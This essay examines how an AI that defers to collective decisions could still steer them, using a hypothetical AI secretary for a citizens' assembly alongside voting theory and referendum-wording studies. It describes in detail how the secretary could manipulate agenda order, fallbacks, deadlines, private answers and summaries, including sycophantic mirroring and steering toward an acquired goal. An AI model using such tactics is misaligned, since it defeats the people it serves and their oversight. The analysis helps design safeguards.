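# How AI can steer the collective decisions it is meant to follow

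## What does it mean for an AI to defer to collective decisions?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. Part of this work is technical, making a system follow a given set of values, and part is normative, deciding what those values should be and who gets to choose them. Procedural deference is one answer to the normative part, in which the AI accepts whatever a specified collective procedure decides. A collective procedure is any agreed way for a group to decide, such as a vote, a referendum or a citizens' assembly. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people, usually a random sample of the population, study an issue together and then decide or recommend something. If the assembly votes to keep a coal plant open, for example, the AI helps to keep it open, even if everything in its training favours closing it.

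### Why follow a procedure and not a list of values?

The argument for deferring to collective decisions starts from moral disagreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) sets out a version that later writers build on. Gabriel argues that no current moral theory is likely to contain the whole truth about morality. Even if someone found the true theory, other people would hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone would probably not change their minds, so building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing AI's principles, and examines three candidates: relying on principles that many traditions already share, such as human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society; and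 adding up the views people actually hold. Procedural deference adopts the third approach as a standing rule of conduct.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) describes a "justificatory gap". A proof that certain norms are right would justify applying them to everybody, but nobody can give one. The justification therefore has to be political, namely that the people affected by the AI's norms had a say in them.

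Steingrüber and Baum also consider the claim that voting gives better answers. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters judge independently, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the electorate grows. With 99 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum object that real electorates almost never meet these conditions. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is a problem for people who favor voting because they doubt that ethics has one. Without independence, the advantage of numbers can disappear. If all 99 voters follow the same AI briefing, the majority is right only as often as the briefing is.

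A fair process can also produce bad norms. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes this objection, noting that majorities have endorsed discriminatory rules. Defenders of deference can exempt some rights from any vote, and Gabriel allows for limits on AI that hold even where an oppressive practice has wide local support. But the more they exempt, the less the AI defers, and somebody still has to decide what to exempt.

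So far, AI deference to collective decisions is mostly a proposal. OpenAI and Anthropic have both started public deliberations about their models' values, but according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), neither has fully incorporated the results.

### Obeying a result and leaving it alone

An AI that defers to a vote follows the result, but much of what determines that result happens earlier, when someone chooses the question and what the voters will read about it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, raises a version of this worry about fair-process views in general: differences in power, expertise and access to information give some actors more influence than others, even when everyone has agreed on the procedure. LaCroix is discussing people and institutions, but an AI that handled the paperwork for the procedure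 would have the same advantages, and perhaps more.

Influence is any effect an AI has on what the people in a collective procedure believe, want or do. Steering is changing the procedure's result in some direction, whether or not anyone intends it. Manipulation is steering by illegitimate means.

People dispute where the line between the last two falls. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) rules out technology that distorts the information people need, limits their options without their knowledge, or presses them towards a conclusion. This standard is hard to apply to a two-page briefing that omits a relevant fact, because every briefing that short has to omit some.

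### An assembly with an AI secretary

In a hypothetical citizens' assembly of 99 members, an AI secretary drafts the agenda, words the questions, writes the briefings, summarises the discussion and flags when a vote is needed. It always carries out the result of each vote. The city has asked the assembly what to do with a disused bus depot, and the members fall into three blocs of 33.

| Bloc (33 members each) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
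|---|---|---|---|
| Housing bloc | Homes | Park | Clinic |
| Park bloc | Park | Clinic | Homes |
| Clinic bloc | Clinic | Homes | Park |

In votes between two options at a time, homes beat the park 66 to 33, the park beats the clinic 66 to 33, and the clinic beats homes 66 to 33. This is a majority cycle, because whichever option wins, there is another option that two thirds of the members prefer.

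1. The secretary reports that the depot's future needs a vote. Had it filed the matter under routine upkeep, the depot would have stayed as it was.
2. It lists the options. If the clinic drops off the list as too expensive, homes beat the park. If the park drops off, the clinic beats homes.
3. It sets the order. If homes face the park first and the winner faces the clinic, the clinic wins. If the clinic faces homes first and the winner faces the park, the park wins.
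4. It words the question and states the fallback, meaning what happens if a proposal fails. "Shall the city build homes on the site?" passes by 66 to 33 if refusal means a park, and fails by the same margin if refusal means a clinic.
5. It writes the briefing. There may be room for the length of the housing waiting list or for the travel time to the nearest clinic, and not for both. When two blocs outvote one, the result flips if 17 members of the majority change sides.
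6. It answers members' questions in private, and can stress cost to one member and fairness to another. No member sees what it told the rest.
7. It summarises the discussion. "Two thirds of you prefer homes to a park" is true. So is "two thirds of you prefer a clinic to homes". A summary with only one of these sentences contains nothing false.
8. It says when the assembly has talked enough. A vote on the day before a visit to an overcrowded surgery may go differently from a vote on the day after.
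9. It carries out the decision. Suppose the clinic wins and a survey then finds that half the site cannot bear a building. The secretary can treat a smaller clinic as a detail, or it can bring the question back to the members.

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) gives a similar list in its definition of procedural pluralism: pluralism in who has authority over the framing of the problem, the categories, the evidence, the aggregation of views, evaluation, revision and appeal. Appeal is the one missing from the depot story, where a member who thinks the summary is wrong can complain only to the secretary that wrote it.

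How much each point matters depends on the members' preferences. The order of votes decides the result here because the blocs' preferences form a cycle. If 60 members put the clinic first and voted accordingly, it would win whatever the order of the two-way votes. The secretary could then change the result only by keeping the clinic off the ballot, by changing members' minds, or through what it did before and after the vote.

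### Intended, trained and incidental steering

Suppose the park wins and a member of the clinic bloc accuses the secretary of tilting the vote. The accusation could be true in quite different ways.

Steering is intended when someone does it to get a particular result. The company that operates the secretary might instruct it to favour the park because the company owns the flats next door. Or the AI might favour the park because it has acquired a goal that a park would serve. People already use AI to steer decisions from the outside. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) describes at least 20,000 AI-generated comments that flooded Southern California's air pollution authority. They appear to have contributed to its decision to scrap a plan to phase out gas appliances.

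Trained steering comes from a bias that training produced and nobody chose. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, notes that language models tend to amplify the most frequent patterns in their training data, and Enríquez and colleagues add that minority views are often under-represented both in that data and in the summaries that models write. If the secretary's training text said a lot about urban parks and little about clinics, its page on the park might be fuller and more persuasive every time. The training method can matter too, because developers tune most assistants on human ratings, and users may prefer agreement to challenge. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that such assistants can mirror a user's view back and so smooth over a real conflict of values. After 99 private conversations, each member might believe that the secretary was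 on their side.

Incidental steering is unavoidable because one option has to go at the top of the page, even when a human clerk with no preference does the work. Simple rewording also changes content. Sharoff gives an example from iDem, a European project that uses language models to simplify text for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The original sentence gave life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the simplified version, babies born in those years "were expected to live 77 years if they were boys" and 81 if they were girls. This is much easier to read, but it shrinks the gap from 4.2 years to 4 and makes a statistic based on death rates at the time look like a forecast for particular babies.

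A single briefing can contain all three kinds of steering, and nobody could tell them apart from the result alone, but they need different remedies. A rule against trying to influence the vote covers only intended steering. To find a trained lean, someone has to look for a pattern across many decisions. Incidental steering never goes away entirely, but the people who run a procedure can stop it from always favouring the same side, for instance by shuffling the order of the options.

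### Where AI already does some of these jobs

No public body has given one AI system all of the secretary's work. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's count of eleven possible uses of AI in a citizens' assembly, from helping with the agenda to writing consensus statements. Governments have so far used AI mostly to read what the public sends in.

In autumn 2025 Engaged California, the state's online deliberation programme, asked state employees how to make government more efficient, and 1,469 of them left 2,477 comments. *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*, by the California Office of Data and Innovation, describes the analysis. The staff planned to have a language model extract and count the proposed solutions, then identify the most popular. The comments were too tangled to count, so the staff sorted them under 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. Researchers built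 the first categories by hand from a random sample, the model applied them to the rest, and people checked its labels. When the model could not place a comment, it sometimes applied all 65 subthemes, so the staff improved its instructions and labelled the last odd cases themselves. The change of goal probably mattered more than the labelling errors, because a set of themes does not show officials what employees want most, as a ranking would have. Officials got themes because the analysts could not reliably count the solutions.

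The state opened the programme to every resident in May 2026 and asked them about AI's effect on work and the economy. Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* describes AI's two roles in this round as answering the staff's plain-language questions about the comments, and categorising and synthesising the comments for the final report. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the themes with the strongest support in October were accountability for harm by AI companies, protection from AI's demands on resources, and rules for safe use. None of these is specifically about jobs, even though the questions were. Residents may have cared more about other things, or the way the comments were categorised may have produced this result. The state has released the raw data, so outsiders can check.

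Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has built a tool that sorts responses to government consultations. DSIT's *Consult*, the official record from May 2025, lists its steps: the tool adds context to the consultation question, labels each response as for or against, generates topics, merges similar ones, rewords them, and assigns responses to them. Each step involves a choice that someone could have made differently. Civil servants can edit the output, and the tool makes no policy decisions. For a review of the water industry, it sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

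The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool's labels for public responses agreed with those of one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The 83% is inflated because the tool had two chances to match. But the tool also did better on the F1 score, a standard measure of agreement between sets of labels, with 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups. The 55% matters for steering because it shows that experienced readers interpreted the same responses differently. Whoever sorts the responses, human or machine, therefore gives ministers one of several defensible accounts of what the public said.

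Other systems take a larger role in the process. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a research system, drafts statements for a group to endorse, and *Habermolt* (2026) presents a publicly deployed platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) observes that people who cast a ballot decide for themselves how their preference will count. When a model interprets their words instead, the model makes part of that choice.

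## How much can an agenda setter decide?

An agenda setter chooses which options a group votes on, and in what order. In the bus depot story, the secretary was the agenda setter and could make homes, the park or the clinic win by rearranging two votes. Every member's preferences were consistent. The majority cycle appeared only when the assembly combined those preferences, because a different pair of blocs formed the majority in each vote.

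With those three options, the worst result the secretary can bring about is still the first choice of a third of the members. With more options, the secretary can do worse, and can sometimes lead the members to a result they all dislike.

### Why a cycle can lead almost anywhere

Suppose first that a policy is a single number, such as a library's weekly opening hours, and that each member prefers numbers closer to their own ideal. The median member's ideal, the one in the middle, then beats any other proposal in a majority vote. If a proposal sets longer hours, the median member and everyone who wants shorter hours vote against it, and a proposal for shorter hours fails in the same way. Majority preferences do not cycle, and once the median member's ideal is on the agenda, it wins whatever the order of the votes.

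This stability usually disappears when a policy has two or more dimensions, such as spending on housing and spending on parks. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, gave each voter an ideal point and assumed that voters prefer policies nearer to it. A chain of majority votes then leads from any policy to any other, unless some policy beats or ties with every other, which requires a very unlikely balance among the voters' ideal points. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can end at a policy even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it.

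Three voters whose ideal policies form the corners of an equilateral triangle are enough to show why. If a circle is drawn around each ideal so that it passes through the current policy, each voter prefers everything inside their own circle. A proposal where two circles overlap therefore gets at least two of the three votes and wins. Two circles fail to overlap only if the current policy lies on the straight line between those two voters' ideals. No policy lies on all three sides of the triangle at once, so every policy, including the one at the centre, loses to some other policy.

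The setter can move the policy outwards by proposing a point just short of its mirror image across one side of the triangle. The two voters at the ends of that side are as far from the current policy as from its mirror image, so the proposal is slightly closer to both of them and wins. Suppose each voter's ideal is 2 units from the centre. Starting at the centre and using each side once, the setter can move the policy to about 2, then 3.5, then 5.3 units away. It is then 4 units from the nearest voter's ideal and more than 7 from the furthest. All three voters would prefer the original policy, even though a majority voted for each change.

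These theorems, often called the chaos theorems, show that a path exists, but not that a real group would follow it. According to *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989), a setter could use such a path only if it knew everyone's preferences and was free to hold as many votes as it liked and jump as far as it liked between proposals. Voters would also have to act on tiny differences between options and judge each vote without thinking about the next.

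### Do voters who look ahead escape?

A member who anticipates later votes might reject an appealing proposal because of the policy it would eventually lead to. In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that this foresight limits a setter who has to fix the whole agenda in advance. The setter can then reach only policies that the fallback does not "cover". Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B.

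Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, study a setter who chooses each proposal after seeing how the last vote went. They call this real-time agenda control, and foresight gives much less protection against it. In their example there are four policies, w, x, y and z. With the assembly's three blocs of 33 as the voters, the preferences are:

| Bloc | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
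|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | z | w | x | y |
| B | x | y | z | w |
| C | y | z | w | x |

The secretary likes w best, then x, then y, then z. The policy in force is z. If members consider only the current vote, y beats z with the votes of B and C, x beats y with A and B, and w beats x with A and C. The assembly ends up with w, although all 99 members prefer z to w.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone else's preferences and there are exactly three rounds. In each round, the secretary proposes a replacement for the policy in force. We can work out what happens by starting from the last round.

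1. In the third round, members simply choose the option they like better. If z is in force, the best the secretary can get through is y. From y it can get x, and from x it can get w. If w is already in force, it leaves it there.
2. In the second round, suppose z is still in force and the secretary proposes y. Accepting leads to x in the third round and rejecting leads to y. Blocs A and B prefer x, so they accept. If y is in force and the secretary proposes x, accepting leads to w and rejecting leads to x. Blocs A and C prefer w, so they accept.
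3. In the first round, z is in force and the secretary proposes y. From the second step, accepting leads to w and rejecting leads to x. Blocs A and C accept.

The assembly ends at w again, although this time the voters foresee how the later votes will go. Bloc A even votes to replace z, its favourite, with y, its least favourite, because it knows z would lose a later vote.

All the members would gain from a pact to reject every proposal and keep z. But in the third round, B and C would accept y over z. Since A knows this, it has no reason to hold out earlier, and the pact fails. Fewer rounds would limit the secretary, since one round ends at y and two end at x, but they would not help everyone, because blocs A and C like x even less than w. An agenda fixed in advance would also stop the secretary at x.

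Ali and colleagues call a choice manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. If the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, a setter with enough rounds gets its favourite from every starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of policies is always enough.

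The condition depends on the setter's whole ranking, as the depot example shows. Suppose homes are the current plan, the secretary wants the park, and there are two rounds. Homes beat the park by 66 to 33, so proposing the park directly fails.

If the secretary ranks the clinic second and homes last, it can still get the park by proposing the clinic in the first round. Members know that if they refuse and keep homes, the secretary will propose the clinic again in the second round and win. If they accept, they will end up with the park, which a majority prefers to the clinic, so the majority accepts.

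If the secretary ranks homes second and the clinic last, the same plan fails. The members know that in the final round the secretary would rather leave homes in place than propose the clinic, so they reject the clinic in the first round and keep the homes.

This second secretary could still get its plan through by announcing a fixed timetable and committing to it. The park faces homes, and the winner faces the clinic. Rejecting the park would now lead to the clinic, so a majority accepts the park. Publishing the agenda in advance therefore does not always protect voters, and Ali and colleagues note that a fixed agenda can suit the setter better when a choice is not manipulable. An AI system running on published instructions that it cannot change might make such a commitment believable more easily than a human chair could.

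### Bundles and deadlines

In the spatial setting, where voters prefer nearer policies, Ali and colleagues prove that almost every arrangement of ideals is manipulable when there are three or more dimensions. With one dimension, the setter cannot replace a policy that lies between its own ideal and the median voter's with one it prefers. This gives a setter a reason to bundle issues. If the assembly is discussing only how many homes to build and how tall they should be, the secretary gains by adding a third question, even one that the assembly has already settled to the secretary's liking.

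Bundling is even more powerful when proposals can move money. Suppose that three blocs share £9 million equally, and the secretary wants all of it for a project that none of them values. Its first proposal takes one bloc's share and gives each of the other two an extra penny. The second takes another bloc's share, again giving the other two a penny each, and the third takes what remains. In the model, three rounds are enough even with far-sighted voters, under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. Real members would probably not vote to take £3 million from a neighbour in return for a penny. But a secretary that knew the smallest gain each bloc would vote for could offer that instead and still keep most of the money.

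This result depends on there being a last round. Ali and colleagues contrast it with two earlier models, by Diermeier and Fong and by Anesi and Seidmann, in which the group can always reopen the question and the setter has much less power. A setter therefore prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or an endless process, and has a reason to invent a deadline if none exists. If the secretary tells the assembly that it must decide by Friday, the assembly has reason to ask who needs the decision by then.

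### One offer and a bad fallback

A setter can also do well with no cycle and only one vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If voters reject it, they get a fallback budget.

Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100 and minds overspending as much as underspending. A fallback of 60 is 40 too low, so this voter accepts any budget between 60 and 140, since it would miss 100 by less than 40. If the other voters judge budgets in the same way, everyone who wants more than 100 accepts too, and the proposal passes. The same reasoning applies to other fallbacks.

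| Fallback | Budget the setter can obtain |
|---|---|
| 0 | just under 200 |
| 30 | just under 170 |
| 60 | just under 140 |
| 90 | just under 110 |
| 100 | 100, the fallback itself |
| 120 | 120, the fallback itself |

As long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, a lower fallback produces a higher budget. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that plans to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for the new one, even though the best size for the new bridge in a standard cost-benefit analysis does not depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a new bridge that all three voters in the example consider too expensive.

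Romer and Rosenthal doubted zero-base budgeting for the same reason. This reform, then before the US Congress, would have required federal agencies to justify their programmes' entire budgets every few years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but legislators may approve more spending when the alternative to an agency's proposal is no programme at all than when it is last year's budget.

### School budgets in Oregon

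Oregon provided a good test because school officials there proposed a budget and local voters accepted or rejected it. A state formula set the fallback, roughly by taking a figure based on the district's 1916 budget and increasing it by 6% a year. More than half a century later, some districts had a fallback of zero. Fallbacks therefore varied widely between districts, for reasons that had little to do with what voters wanted at the time.

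Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools could not operate on a fallback below about $211 per pupil. After allowing for income, taxes and the number of pupils per family, proposals were about 14% higher where the fallback was just below this threshold than where it was just above. The standard error implies a wide range for this difference, from roughly 4% to 25%.

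Voters' knowledge of the fallback also mattered. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, and voters behaved as if this money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimate that officials could add it to the budget without cutting local taxes, which raised proposed spending by about 30%. Because voters overlooked the aid, the fallback also looked worse to them than it was, sometimes low enough to close the schools. A setter can therefore benefit from the fallback without controlling it if voters are mistaken about what it is.

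The officials' power had limits, though. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt, and the others had to hold further votes. By the study's estimates, asking for $50 too much per pupil, when the average proposal was $957, would cut the expected vote in favour from 53.5% to 44.6%. Officials also seemed to learn little from defeat. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again and three asked for more.

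In 1987 Oregon raised the fallback, so that until 1990 a district whose voters rejected the budget could still spend at least as much as the year before, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts because the fallback changed within the same districts, though other things in Oregon may also have changed over those years.

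The effect seems to depend on the size of the district. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions (1992)* finds that, among 544 school districts in New York State, large ones behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* finds that large Oregon districts in 1981–86 used low fallbacks, and the implied threat of closing schools, to get higher spending than voters wanted. Perhaps officials in a small district find it harder to bluff people they know.

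### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. Their paper, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), reports that preliminary meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions, and the club was to decide by majority vote at one meeting. Levine and Plott had a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed a sequence of questions meant to lead to the fleet they favoured, and the club chose it.

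One meeting is weak evidence, because nobody knows what the club would have chosen under a different agenda. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory experiments in which they paid volunteers according to which option their group chose, so that they could keep preferences the same and change only the agenda. Groups with different agendas chose different options, usually but not always the ones the agendas were designed to produce. Levine and Plott concluded that controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to steer a group's choice "within a range of circumstances", but they did not yet know where that range ends.

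The flying club example is closer to the secretary's work than the school budget example. Nobody threatened the club's members with a bad fallback, but they had too many possible fleets to compare directly, so somebody had to break the choice into questions. An assembly with hundreds of possible plans for a site would have to do the same.

### How far can the setter really go?

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967, before the chaos theorems, that majority cycles hardly matter in practice. With many voters, he expected them to occur only among a few similar policies near the centre of opinion. Taken literally, this is wrong in McKelvey's setting, where any cycle covers the whole space. But Feld and colleagues worked out another form of his practical point that does hold.

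Their measure is the "yolk". In a two-dimensional space, a median line is a line with no more than half the voters' ideals on either side of it, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. If the yolk's radius is zero, no proposal can beat its centre. If its radius is r, a winning proposal can be at most 2r further from the centre than the policy it replaces. A policy that starts at distance d from the centre can therefore be at most d + 2kr from it after k votes.

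The triangle of three voters favours the setter because its yolk is large. The yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle, and its radius is 1, while the voters' ideals are only 2 from the centre. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most larger groups. If an assembly's yolk had a radius of 0.1 in the same units, getting from the centre to the triangle's endpoint, 5.3 units away, would take at least 27 votes instead of three, and the proposals would have to swing far from side to side. Moving towards the centre takes at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk.

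This seems to conflict with Ali and colleagues' finding that a setter can move the assembly to the setter's ideal policy even when the members nearly agree. The two findings are compatible because the far-sighted result is still a policy that a chain of majority votes could reach, with one vote per round. So when members nearly agree, the setter may still get what it wants, but it needs many more rounds. A small yolk is less reassuring when the setter can combine policies with payments, because people who agree about policy may still compete for money.

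Procedural rules can further limit how far an agenda setter can move policy. Feld and colleagues consider a rule that each proposal must stay within a set distance of the current policy. If the yolk has a radius of 1 and the maximum step is 6, a policy 10 units from the centre can move outwards by only about 0.6 units per vote, compared with up to 2 without the rule.

Parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put the status quo into the last vote, so the final result has to beat it. In the four-policy example, w would lose that vote to the status quo, z, by 99 to 0, and the secretary would have to settle for y, well short of its goal. But if the secretary can bring a series of separate bills, each with its own final vote, it can still get to w in three steps. And if the status quo is very bad, the final vote becomes a take-it-or-leave-it offer like those in Oregon.

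Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers voting on one dimension at a time. Each vote then has a median that wins, which removes the cycle. But somebody still has to decide what the dimensions are. Suppose that the three blocs have these ideal budgets, in millions of pounds, and prefer budgets closer to them:

| Bloc | Housing | Parks | Total |
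|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If the assembly votes on housing and then on parks, the median preference is £2 million for each, so the assembly spends £4 million in total. If it votes first on the total and then on how to divide it, the median preferences are for a total of £6 million and an equal split, so it spends £3 million on each. Both procedures take one issue at a time and neither contains a cycle, but the second leads to 50% more spending.

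An assembly may be open to other influence even when no agenda can change its choice. *No Way Out* (Anesi and Yu, 2025) models a committee that repeatedly tries out policies and learns from the results. If there is always one policy that beats every other, changing the agenda has no effect, but getting an interest group's policy adopted once never reduces how often the committee adopts it over time. When the agenda does matter, getting the policy adopted once can backfire, because the trial changes what the committee learns and so what it chooses next.

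### Which limits would bind an AI secretary?

Oregon's officials lost votes partly because they misjudged what people would accept. An AI secretary that had read every comment and talked to every member would probably make fewer of these mistakes. If it wanted the largest budget and knew the voters perfectly, every proposal would pass narrowly. This knowledge would also help it find a path through a cycle, although working out where every possible agenda leads is hard when there are many options.

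Feld and colleagues derive the limit set by the yolk for a setter who already knows everyone's preferences, so it would still hold if the secretary knew more. A cap on the number of votes would therefore still restrict how far the secretary could move a decision away from the centre. A final vote against the original status quo would also restrict the secretary, provided the secretary could not avoid it by introducing a new bill.

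Other limits depend on who controls the procedure. Voting on one issue at a time restrains the secretary only if somebody else defines the issues, and open-ended reconsideration restrains it only if it cannot set the deadline. In all these models, only the setter can make proposals. If any member could add an option or ask for another vote, the secretary would lose much of its advantage, however well it knew the members.

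The depot remains a hard case. Homes, the park and the clinic are each one bloc's favourite, so the order of votes can matter even if the assembly never moves to an extreme option. If everyone prefers all three to an empty depot, a final vote between the winner and the empty depot would not rule out any of them either.

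## How much do wording, option order and defaults change a vote?

Agenda setters get their way by choosing which votes take place. The secretary can also affect a vote whose subject and date are already fixed by writing the question, ordering the options and deciding what happens to people who express no choice. Most of these effects amount to a few percentage points, and they tend to be larger when people know little about the issue.

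### "Do you agree?"

In January 2012 the Scottish Government, run by the pro-independence Scottish National Party, proposed to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" In response, Lord Ashcroft, a former deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, polled 3,090 Scottish adults, split into three groups that each answered a different question. PR Newswire's *Ashcroft Poll Reveals Bias in SNP'S Referendum Question* (2012) gives the results.

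| Question | For independence | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? | 41% | 59% |
| Do you agree or disagree that Scotland should be an independent country? | 39% | 61% |
| Should Scotland "become an independent country" or "remain part of the United Kingdom"? | 33% | 67% |

With about 1,030 people in each group, the difference between 41% and 39% could easily be chance, but the drop to 33% is too large for that. Compared with the first question, the third drops the word "agree", names the alternative, and uses "become", which makes independence sound like more of a change. The poll cannot show which of these differences mattered.

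The usual explanation for the pull of "agree" is acquiescence bias: people tend to go along with whatever statement they are given, especially if they have no firm view. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, quoted by Eaton (2012), thought the wording sent people "down a particular cognitive chute" towards reasons to agree. A voter quoted by Ashcroft (2013), in *Electoral Commission rejects SNP’s biased referendum question*, said you can say no, "but it goes against the grain".

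Wording appeared to affect support for Scottish independence even after years of public debate. In *Would the Scots vote for independence?*, Ford, Johns and Garry randomly gave 2,837 Scots one of three questions in 2021. Support was above 50% with a "Do you agree" question. When the options were to remain in the United Kingdom or leave it, support was below the 45% recorded in the 2014 referendum. The question used in 2014 produced a result in between. The gap between the highest and lowest results was only just statistically significant, and Ford and colleagues warn that such experiments show the direction of an effect better than its size. They also point out that a referendum question gives the two campaigns their names, and so can shape the argument for months before the vote.

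### How the Electoral Commission tests a question

The Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees British elections and referendums, assessed the Scottish question before the vote. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* describes the research, which consisted of in-depth interviews with 203 people and ten focus groups with another 62. Participants found the question clear and could answer it as they intended. But both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" leaned towards yes. They did not expect this to affect the result much, except perhaps by swaying people who were very undecided or "easily led". Ipsos recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish Government accepted the change immediately.

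The Commission tested whether people understood the question and thought it fair. Under its guidelines, a question is neutral if it does not mislead voters or encourage them to look more favourably on one answer than another, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *EU referendum should not be "Yes/No" question* (2015). The Commission did not measure how many votes the word "agree" would change, and 203 interviews could not have detected a shift of two or three points.

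The European Union referendum shows how much weight the Commission gave to perceived fairness. In 2013 research described in a post on the LSE politics blog, a few people did not know whether the UK was already a member. Adding the word "remain" solved that problem, but some people saw bias in every version with yes and no as the answers. The government's 2015 bill nevertheless proposed "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with yes and no as the answers. The Commission judged this question "not significantly leading" but still asked for a change, because the question mentioned only staying and made it the "yes" answer. If the country voted to stay, leave campaigners might not accept the result as legitimate. The final ballot paper therefore offered "remain" and "leave".

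Polls suggest that the change also affected support. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two split-sample polls from 2015. In one, the lead for staying in was 18 points with the yes/no question and 10 with wording close to the final version. In the other, it was 27 and 18. Each voter in a hundred who switches sides changes the lead by two points, so these differences amount to four or five voters in a hundred, if nobody moves to "don't know".

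The UK voted to leave in 2016 by 52% to 48%, a smaller margin than either shift in the lead. The old question still might not have kept the country in, because the polls took place a year before the vote, when few people were paying attention to Europe, and the long campaign probably weakened the effect.

### Why is no wording neutral in every respect?

Fixing one problem with a question tends to cause another. A yes/no question has to give one side the word "yes". Naming both outcomes avoids this, but one name has to come first, and the names have associations of their own. For example, Ford and colleagues expected some pro-European supporters of Scottish independence to feel uncomfortable voting for "Leave".

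McEwen argues in *A Question of Fairness?* that even the revised Scottish question was bound to be ambiguous, because nobody could know what independence would involve until governments had negotiated it. A longer question could have mentioned the currency or EU membership, but somebody would have had to choose which consequences to mention and whose forecast to believe.

A test like the Commission's can still remove faults that people on both sides recognise. The Scottish Affairs Committee (2012), a committee of the UK Parliament, wanted the Commission to do this work so that the Scottish National Party would not be "both player and referee". But independence does not guarantee clear wording. Cohen (2026) reports in *Maryland voters skeptical of Democrats' redistricting amendment, polls show* that Maryland's highest court drafted the wording of a 2026 amendment on electoral districts, and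 that one pollster believed it confused most voters. A court may write a legally accurate sentence that few people can follow. Testing the wording on voters would reveal this problem, whoever wrote it.

### When does wording matter most?

Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann found one of the larger effects in a 2014 experiment, summarised by The Journalist's Resource. They showed 828 people a ballot question on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted for it when the title was "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", and slightly more than 50% did when it was "Protect Marriage". The titles most influenced people who were unsure about the issue.

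These participants had no campaign to tell them what the measure was. Craig Burnett, a political scientist interviewed in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026), co-authored another survey experiment in 2015 that shows how much this matters. He and a colleague chose two subjects on which they expected people to be hard to move, same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, and found that simple changes to the text still had significant effects. The effects were much weaker among participants who also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. A voter who knows that a familiar organisation opposes a measure has less need to rely on the title to work out what the measure does. Few will read the law itself. In a smaller follow-up, only 6% of participants clicked on a link to the full text.

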